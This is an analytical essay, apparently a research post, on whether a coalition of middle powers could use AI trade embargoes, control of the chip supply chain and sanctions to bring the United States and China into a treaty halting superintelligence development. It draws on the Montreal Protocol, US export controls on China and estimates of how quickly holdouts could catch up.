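Members would then control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. An American developer, for example, could lose much of its business in every member country. Members would also agree in advance on red lines for dangerous AI research, with a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would start with stricter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

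All the members would impose each penalty together. A superpower would know beforehand what penalty a given step would bring, and if it retaliated, it would face the whole group rather than one country.

The agreement leaves inspection to a separate treaty, such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. A superpower could end the penalties by accepting the same inspections as everyone else. As the coalition grew, each superpower would also worry that the other might join first and add its market to the embargo. The plan expects that both would eventually prefer cooperation to being the last major country outside.

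MIRI's proposed treaty would begin with both superpowers as members, so its economic terms are aimed at other countries. A November 2025 MIRI post proposes letting new members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial AI. Wealthier members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and restrict those countries' access to raw materials and other inputs for AI. If that failed, it could impose wider trade restrictions and visa bans.

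The aid is for countries that might find membership too expensive. Monitoring costs a small state more relative to its economy, and the state may have little intelligence infrastructure to build on. MIRI expects the United States, China and the other founders to do much of the monitoring work in the early years, when it is most expensive. This would make joining cheaper for small countries but also give them a reason to wait until the founders had finished that early work.

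Companies could also lobby their governments to stay out of the treaty, because obeying it could lose them business to less careful foreign competitors. An import ban protects them at home. It would work better against a paid service than against an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. A member could forbid its companies to use such a model, but customs officers could not stop the file at the border.

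### Who would have to sign

The richest middle powers could easily meet the GDP condition but would fall far short on population. The table uses rounded 2025 figures from the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations.

| | GDP ($ trillion) | Population (million) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.1 | 450 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 123 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 70 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 40 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 52 |
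| Australia | 1.8 | 27 |
| **All six** | **35.4 (30% of the world)** | **762 (9%)** |
| **Needed** | **23.4 (20%)** | **1,646 (20%)** |
| All six and India | 39.5 (34%) | 2,226 (27%) |
| The EU and India alone | 25.2 (22%) | 1,914 (23%) |

The six would need about 880 million more people to meet the population condition. India alone has enough. Without India, China or the United States, they would need at least four more countries, and four would be enough only if they were among the largest. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have about 990 million people. Measuring GDP by purchasing power lowers the six's share to about 23%, but population would still be the limiting condition.

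The EU and India could start the agreement without anyone else. That makes the threshold look easier to reach than a list of seven or ten signatories would suggest, but it also gives India a very strong bargaining position.

India has shown little interest in taking sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India preserve their room for manoeuvre between rival systems of AI governance by delaying, aligning with one side on only some questions, and acting as go-betweens. An agreement that cut India off from both American and Chinese AI would remove much of that room. India also did not sign September's joint call for control of frontier AI when it came out, and neither did Japan or Britain, although the call imposed no trade restrictions.

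Another recent test came from REAIM, a series of summits on military AI that middle powers started. More than 50 countries endorsed the 2023 summit's text, including both superpowers, the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the 2024 text, including the United States but not China. Neither superpower endorsed the 2026 text, which had 40 endorsements by late February, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. Other states may have had their own reasons for staying away, but support fell when both superpowers stayed out, even though the text required much less than an embargo would.

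### The ozone precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that trade rules can help bring more states into a treaty. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, foams, electronics and spray cans.

According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the United States banned CFC propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar measures. The early bans gave the United States a negotiating position, and it proposed international controls that would begin with aerosols. They did not persuade the European Community, which preferred to limit production capacity. Talks began in 1981, but by March 1985 governments had agreed only on a general commitment to protect the ozone layer and cooperate on research.

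Two months later, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In October 1986, DuPont, a major American producer of CFCs, said that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Governments agreed on the protocol eleven months later.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then stopped trading the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that this removed the competitive advantage of staying outside. Non-members could get an exemption if they showed they were meeting the limits. From 1993, members also had to count exports to non-members as their own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

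Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990, members also created a fund to help them switch, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By September 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, and today every UN member belongs to it.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the trade ban, because the money, the extra time and the new chemicals arrived at about the same time. Joining was also cheaper than companies had predicted. American industry had insisted that no affordable alternatives existed, but later case studies cited by the OECD found that many firms gave up CFCs faster or at lower cost than expected. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefits in the trillions, and calculated that the benefits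 of cutting CFCs would have exceeded the costs even if no other country had done it. The trade ban therefore pushed countries towards giving up CFCs when many could afford to and some would have wanted to anyway.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the middle-powers agreement cites as a precedent, came closer to using trade to move a superpower. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States had not ratified the convention by the time it took effect in April 1997. The Senate approved it five days before that deadline. But the United States had already signed the convention and committed to destroying its chemical weapons, so the trade rule helped it finish something it had largely decided to do.

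| | Montreal Protocol | Middle-powers agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to start | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |
| Leading producers | Inside from the start | Outside at first |
| What a holdout gives up by joining | Some chemicals | The chance to build superintelligence |
| Substitute | New chemicals within a few years | Existing AI and specialised systems |

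The share of the market that members control at the start makes a large difference. Members of the Montreal Protocol could shut outsiders out of most of the market for CFCs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, so the middle powers could pass both 20% tests with only a small share of the activity they wanted to stop. For AI services, they would mostly be customers refusing to buy from the leading suppliers.

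Countries that buy American AI have some power too. The six rich members in the table produce about two-fifths of the world's GDP outside the United States. If American companies' foreign AI sales are proportional to GDP, a complete import ban by these members would cost the companies about two-fifths of those sales. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that five American technology companies will make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. They need customers to recover that spending, and losing Europe and Japan could make investors more cautious. This might slow AI development even if the United States still refused to sign a treaty.

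### How large a penalty would it take?

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why the ozone treaty worked and the climate treaties mostly did not. His paper *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that an effective climate treaty must get countries to join, get members to comply, and require large cuts in emissions. The UN's framework convention on climate change had nearly every country as a member and perfect compliance, but it required no cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required modest cuts, but the United States stayed out, and Canada joined but missed its target by a wide margin. China and India joined because the protocol did not require them to cut anything.

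The main difficulty is free riding, in which a country stays out and benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own. A halt has the same problem, because a country that stayed outside would be just as safe from superintelligence as the countries that took on the burden of preventing it. Even a middle power that badly wanted a halt could hope that others would confront the United States on its behalf.

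Barrett describes two uses for trade restrictions. Some stop foreign producers from undercutting those that obey the treaty. A border tax can do this, and so would MIRI's import bans on AI services. Blunter restrictions, like the embargoes at the top of the middle-powers agreement's scale, are meant simply to make staying out expensive. He thinks strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. An embargo also hurts the country imposing it, so the target may doubt that it will happen or last.

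Trade threats have changed US policy before. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products, including Florida citrus fruit, to begin less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida could be decisive. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett uses the case to show that a credible threat may never have to be carried out. The European threat, however, targeted a policy that the United States could drop without losing much.

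William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) examined how large a trade penalty would have to be for countries to accept the cost of cutting emissions. In its model, 15 countries and regions each decided whether to join a club whose members set a minimum carbon price and put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no stable club made large cuts. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. With a price of $100, even a 10% tariff fell well short of bringing them all in, because the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the carbon price.

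A country joins when it would lose more by staying out than by joining. A state that could never build superintelligence gives up little by joining a halt, so modest penalties or some free computing power may be enough to persuade it. A state near the frontier might think joining means giving up the chance to become the world's dominant power. Tom Davidson of Forethought, for example, suggests that American superintelligence could leave the United States producing 99% of world GDP.

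A rough calculation shows how hard it would be for trade penalties to outweigh the prize of winning a race to superintelligence. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, estimate that ending all foreign trade would cost the United States 2–8% of its GDP a year. At the highest figure, five years of isolation would cost 40% of one year's GDP. If winning the race doubled the American economy for ten years, the gain would be ten times present annual GDP. A government that thought the race carried no danger would then accept five years of isolation for any chance of winning above 4%.

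The estimate is for an economy that has had time to adjust. A sudden embargo could hurt more, particularly if it stopped the supply of AI chips, but the coalition could cut off only part of America's foreign trade.

A government convinced that the race to superintelligence might kill everyone hardly needs an embargo to make it stop. An embargo matters most to a government that is worried but undecided, or whose ministers disagree, because losing a few per cent of GDP could strengthen those who already want a treaty.

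The proposal concedes that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) predicts that some powerful actors will want superintelligence too much to be deterred, and concludes that a coalition must make it impossible for them to build it.

The expectation that one superpower's joining would bring in the other has a similar weakness. Suppose all six rich members and India have joined, with 34% of world GDP between them. If China joined too, the coalition would have about half of world GDP, and an embargo would hurt the United States much more. China would also have stopped racing to build superintelligence. An American government that had been racing only because it feared a Chinese victory could then join. But one that wanted superintelligence for its own advantage would be ahead of everyone, with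 its main competitor out of the race.

China would have to consider this before joining. It would be stopping its own programme in the hope that the coalition could stop the American one. The chain reaction therefore works best if both superpowers are racing mainly out of fear. In that case, they might also accept a direct deal, as MIRI proposes.

### Retaliation

The United States has already shown how it might respond to foreign rules that hurt its technology companies. In February 2025, Donald Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada because of its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August he threatened to raise tariffs on countries that kept such taxes or rules and to restrict their purchases of American chips. In December, the US Trade Representative's office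 named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

The EU kept its main digital laws despite the threats. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and Elon Musk's X €120 million in December. The EU has a much larger economy than Canada, which supports the idea that countries should face retaliation as a group. But these laws let American companies keep selling in Europe. Washington would probably respond far more strongly to restrictions meant to stop its companies from building their most valuable product.

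Members punishing the United States would also depend on it for AI models and chips. In June 2026, according to Brookings, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Even projects meant to reduce this dependence rely on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

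Brookings expects the United States to react even to a much milder project, with middle powers pooling their money and purchasing to develop some AI of their own. Washington could put conditions on chip licences, add requirements to cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August said countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. An agreement to embargo American AI would conflict directly with those expectations.

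Joint escalation does not fully solve this problem, because the United States can approach members one at a time. It might offer South Korea cheaper access to frontier models while threatening Japan's car exports. When a commenter raised this, a co-author agreed that the first version had not dealt with it and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might keep members from leaving after the coalition formed, but they would make governments more reluctant to sign.

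The EU can adopt ordinary trade measures by a qualified majority of governments, but foreign-policy sanctions need unanimity. An embargo could therefore stall if the United States persuaded one of the 27 governments to oppose it.

Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle than it was when Barrett wrote. A government could defend an embargo under the WTO's national security exception, though the United States might dispute that. *Recalibration, Shielding and Containment* (Alschner, 2025) describes both superpowers as operating increasingly outside WTO norms, while other countries reduce their dependence on trade with them. If this continues, American retaliation will hurt those countries less, but the embargo would also hurt the United States less.

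### Would middle powers want to use their leverage this way?

Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the approach misjudges what middle powers can do and what they want. He praises the middle-powers agreement for setting out honestly what it would take to change AI development from outside. But he calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and thinks the rewards for defection make it impossible to sell. He believes that no American government will let foreigners decide its AI policy, and that openly trying to constrain the United States has made Washington more hostile to international agreements.

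Leicht also objects that AI safety groups ask middle powers to use their limited influence on a global good when their governments are worried about their own security and income. He would rather have the groups help these governments prepare for the misuse of AI and for the loss of jobs and revenue to American companies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers should import frontier AI. This would give them the benefits of the technology, but an embargo on American AI services would then hurt them more.

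Supporters of the agreement can reply that avoiding extinction is a national interest. The same co-author argues that it would be hard to buy off a government that expected even the best outcome of superintelligence to leave its country under American control. This is a good answer if governments hold that belief strongly, but few have shown that they do. Even a government that believed all of this could free ride by leaving the confrontation to others.

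Schwab and colleagues, who mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, say the published record cannot yet show whether Leicht is right. They agree that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but think these countries can build the institutions and procedures around such treaties. A lot is left to build, because almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI models in these jurisdictions has the power to act on its findings, and the agreement's penalties depend on someone being able to establish that a red line has been crossed.

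Leicht does say that middle powers with important positions in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage over AI development. He calls using it "economically suicidal", but he can imagine governments doing it if AI damaged their economies or security badly enough. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* gives controls on exports of ASML's chipmaking machines as an example. His view partly matches the agreement's mechanism, but he expects middle powers to use this leverage only in desperation, whereas the agreement needs them to organise its use in advance.

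Waiting could weaken middle powers' trade threats. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the agreement's authors, predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of the economy. A superpower whose machines could produce most of what it now imports would have little reason to fear an embargo.

Forethought's Davidson shares the worry about shrinking leverage but would use it for a different purpose. His proposal is mainly for democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose help the United States needs to beat China. They supply AI chips and the equipment to make them, and they give Washington diplomatic and military support. Forethought proposes that in return they demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed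 forces. To strengthen their position, they should use as much American AI as they can, invest in the companies and host their data centres, so that cutting them off becomes expensive. If Washington refused, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

Davidson includes a pause in the plan, but only as something to demand if the United States is heading for total dominance. He expects Washington to refuse if it thinks the risk of losing control of AI is low, and he regards a pause as a stopgap because somebody will build superintelligence eventually. The more lasting demand is that superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. He admits that this might require the United States to give AI political and military power permanently, which Americans could well consider insane.

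The two plans are hard to combine. The middle-powers agreement restricts purchases of American AI, while Davidson recommends buying more of it. His threat to supply China works only if China is still racing, but the agreement's members would have to refuse both superpowers. A government in London or Seoul would have to choose between the two plans. Access to the best models would bring benefits within months that it could show voters. Joining the agreement would mean giving up some of that access for a halt that would begin only if enough other countries also joined.

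## How much leverage does control of AI chips give?

Some of the countries that would be hurt most by embargoing American AI also make the machines, chips and memory it runs on. They could threaten the United States more directly by refusing to supply these than by refusing to buy its AI, because no country outside the current supply chain can make comparable chips.

According to MIRI, only a few companies are involved in making AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in a couple of plants in Taiwan, using ASML's Dutch-built machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron dominate the HBM market.

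China is trying to replace every part of this chain. Epoch AI has assessed China's progress by comparing Nvidia with Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips.

| Part | Leading firms | Home government | China's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | Huawei, whose best chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 of 2022 |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
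| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML | Netherlands | Probably none until after 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, about two generations behind |

A government can control what factories in other countries ship. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software, which covers practically every advanced chip. ASML's machines also contain American parts, including a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego, so shipping one to a Chinese factory may require permission from both the Dutch and American governments.

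To induce states to join, MIRI's treaty would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, while letting members use their chips under supervision. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out, and inspectors would check that no outsider was renting a member's cluster over the internet. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its own clusters, so it could not join to get chips and then leave with them.

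Access to chips becomes a reward for joining only once the coalition can credibly cut off everyone else. Until then, a country like Britain can buy chips without inspection, so membership would offer it something it already has and add inspections.

### Which coalitions could cut off the supply?

The United States and its allies have the best technology at every stage of the AI chip supply chain. They could deny advanced chips to any country except China, which would still have its own, though inferior, chips.

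Middle powers could do more without the United States than their small share of AI computing power suggests. Together, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could stop most new chips from reaching either superpower. American factories could not quickly replace TSMC's, and they would still need Dutch machines. Existing data centres would keep running, but the lack of new chips would soon matter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth held steady at that rate, about 60% of the world's AI computing power would be less than a year old, so a country cut off for a year would have only about two-fifths of what it had expected.

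These governments would be taking an enormous risk. All four depend on the United States for security, Taiwan most of all, and Washington could stop American parts from reaching ASML. Suppliers also lose control of chips once they deliver them. As a remedy, Forethought suggests that much later, when governments take superintelligence seriously, allies could demand kill switches on American data centres before sending more chips. The switches are meant to guarantee access to American AI, but they could also enforce a halt.

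MIRI thinks that if China joined the United States and its allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The remaining holdouts would be countries that neither make such chips nor lead in AI. Control of chips therefore gives more leverage over these countries than over the United States and China, the two most likely to build superintelligence.

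### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the American controls

The United States has used the chip supply chain against China since October 2022, when it began to require licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. American toolmakers lost business that the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still accept, so the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar controls.

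After lobbying by the first Trump administration, the Netherlands had already let ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China lapse in 2019, and the machine was never shipped. ASML kept selling China its older models, which use deep ultraviolet light. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding on restricting some of those too. Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, about nine and eleven months after the American ones.

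The Netherlands and Japan adopted export controls partly because they, like the United States, worried about China's military. The United States could also use its rule on foreign products to block Dutch and Japanese sales without either government's consent, and in 2024 it told them it was considering this. That September the Dutch extended their licensing to two more ASML models. In December the United States exempted both countries from a broader version of the rule because they had controls of their own.

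Two rich countries restricted a very profitable trade within a year, without a treaty or a crisis, which is fairly encouraging for the halt plans. But both were American allies, and they only had to keep a technology from another country, not give it up themselves. Chinese chipmakers also used the delay to stock up on machines.

### What the controls did to China

China has stayed far behind in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, even counting the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so some of this gap would exist even without export controls. But IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes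 DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Huawei picked up customers that Nvidia could no longer serve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had become the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as the year before. Together, those chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million.

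Huawei's AI chip output still depends on foreign parts that export controls were supposed to block. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

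The controls have given Huawei a protected market but made it hard for Huawei to supply it. This could change as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but Nvidia will also get much more computation from each unit of memory.

Smugglers made up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Smuggling may also explain why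 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

Reselling the banned chips is legal inside China, so American investigators can catch smugglers only before the chips arrive. A halt coalition would have the same problem with any large country that refused to join.

### What China did in return

China responded mostly by restricting mineral exports. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that electronics makers need. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States, a day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. During the tariff war of April 2025 it also restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce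 secretary, said that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to restore the supply of those materials.

The chips were H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. The United States had restricted them in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. So it did use chips to bargain with China, and it got magnets in return. This is probably the most important episode for the halt plans, because MIRI would deny non-members raw materials for the AI supply chain, and China is the main source of several of them. A coalition that cut China off from chips would have to be ready to do without Chinese minerals.

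Beijing then restricted H20 imports. It may have been bargaining for something better or protecting Huawei. Either way, a threat to withhold chips is less frightening to a government that is already refusing some.

In December 2025 the Trump administration offered to allow sales of a better chip, the H200, to China in return for a cut of the revenue. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip the administration had ever approved for China. Documents released by a House committee show that by the end of May 2026 it had licensed the export of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

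Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so if these were all H200s, they would have added more than a quarter to China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They would also have been useful for frontier work. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation.

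Few of the H200 chips approved for export to China arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, called the shipments "trivial" in July 2026 (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, pointed to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in one quarter, but by November Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips again, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. At about $31,000 a chip, the price MIRI used for an H100, that quarter's sales come to fewer than 80,000 chips.

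Washington tightened another part of its policy the same month. Chinese companies had generally been free to rent advanced chips in other countries, but since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to supply data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips will go on to China from there. American-owned data centres in those countries can get an exemption. The United States is willing to sell China some older chips while it tries to stop Chinese companies from using better ones abroad.

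### Would China sign an agreement to get chips?

The United States imposed its chip controls to stay ahead of China, not to bring it into an agreement, and did not offer to lift them in return for a limit on AI. Four years of controls provide good evidence that denying chips can slow a rival, but much less evidence about whether it can persuade a rival to sign a treaty.

The limited indirect evidence seems mostly discouraging. Beijing has supported domestic chipmakers, found ways to retaliate, and shown no sign of becoming more willing to limit AI. After four years of controls, it would be even more likely to distrust a demand to halt that did not also bind American companies.

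Chinese companies still want Western chips. DeepSeek was serving most of its users on Western hardware when SemiAnalysis examined it, and using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model. A treaty that bound the United States equally and gave Chinese companies chips for permitted uses would offer them something valuable. Nobody has made that offer, and it will become less appealing as Chinese chips improve.

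### How the leverage decays

Denying China chips would become less effective even if China never made a better chip, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate a factor of about six.

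Suppose a halt freezes the leading country's AI at its present level, and a holdout has 1% as much computing power. The holdout catches up when the computing power needed to reach that level has fallen a hundredfold. If this requirement falls by a factor r each year and the holdout has a share s of the leader's computing power, catching up takes ln(1/s) ÷ ln(r) years.

| Holdout's share of the leader's computing power | Years if the requirement falls sixfold a year | Threefold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
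|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 0.1% | 3.9 | 6.3 | 17.0 |

The 1.5-fold rate is hypothetical and illustrates what a partly successful ban on research might achieve. If research progress continues at threefold a year, cutting the holdout's chips from 1% to 0.1% gains the coalition about two years. Slowing research progress to 1.5-fold a year, with the holdout's chips still at 1%, gains about seven.

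The calculation assumes that the holdout's computing power stays constant, that it uses the same share of it for training as the leader did, and that it gets each improvement as soon as anyone finds it. The last assumption is the weakest, because the historical trend comes from many companies with huge numbers of chips to experiment on. A country with 1% of the chips would discover less by itself, though it might do better by reading other countries' papers or stealing their methods.

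The first assumption could be wrong in the other direction. If the holdout's own factories increased its computing power 2.5-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.3. Old chips wearing out would not help the coalition much. IFP notes that developers have kept training frontier models on a generation of chips for roughly four years. Even if half of a holdout's chips failed in that time, a threefold annual improvement would make each remaining chip 81 times as useful, so the holdout would still be about 40 times better off.

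This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist it, even in countries outside the treaty. That could slow a small holdout a great deal, because it would have few discoveries to borrow. The ban would slow China less if it stayed out, because it has many capable researchers of its own.

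No ban could rule out a sudden drop in the computation AI needs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold by itself, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4.

After enough progress in AI, a holdout state might not need special chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could arrange secretly. If progress cut that share threefold each year, it would fall to roughly 0.1% after four years. A government might be able to hide that many devices, and a coalition that controlled only AI chip factories could not stop it.

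### Why Plan A gives a hidden project more than a decade

Plan A's figures look much more reassuring. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving too few for a secret project to reach an intelligence explosion within a decade. Astral Codex Ten explains that the biggest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, and that sales records would lead inspectors to most of the other chips.

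One of Plan A's authors has explained the reasoning behind the decade. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them go to AI research. The secret project has about 500,000, or 0.5% of the research total. For a 0.5% share, the formula above gives only three to five years.

The formula estimates how long a holdout would take to match what the leader could do when it stopped, whereas Plan A estimates how long a hidden project would take to reach an intelligence explosion, which is presumably well beyond that point. Plan A also assumes that the hidden project would learn little from outside. Under Plan A, capability would rise mainly by adding chips, partly so that there are fewer new algorithms to leak. But Plan A would also require companies to publish their algorithms, and a secret project could read them too.

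The 98.5% figure also assumes that two governments have agreed to admit each other's inspectors. A state outside the agreement could refuse inspections and would not need to hide its activities.

The smuggling figures give some reason to doubt even the 98.5%. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips in China made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A expects to escape. Many of them are probably in large data centres that inspectors could find, but their sales records would lead to front companies in other countries.

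### Models that anyone can download

A chip embargo also cannot remove the models a country already has. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it. Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Training DeepSeek-R1 would have exceeded MIRI's limit, but the model fits on 16 H100s, the most MIRI would let anyone keep unmonitored.

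A government that wanted a capable model for its intelligence service could run one on a few smuggled servers, which weakens both the threat to holdouts and the reward for members. An embargo would matter more to a country that wanted AI throughout its economy, because serving millions of people takes many chips. MIRI expects that non-members could not run high-end models at a competitive cost.

Published weights also let a holdout's researchers improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch, so the catch-up times in the table may be too long. If China joined a treaty, it could stop its companies from publishing new models, but the old ones would remain in circulation. A halt would keep them valuable for longer, because nobody would be allowed to train anything much better.

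## Would sanctions and threats of force bring in holdouts?

If a state has enough chips and published models to keep developing AI without the coalition's supplies, members could impose sanctions or threaten to wreck its AI project. The plans use sanctions to pressure a reluctant government to sign, and force to stop any state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has signed.

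If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's agreement, presumes that unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. Members could therefore regard a holdout as a lawful target even if its companies were only continuing to train large commercial models.

### What the plans authorise

Article XII of MIRI's draft lets members take "protective actions" if they have credible evidence that a state or other group is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. These actions begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The last resort is targeted cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. Except in an emergency, members must try the milder measures first.

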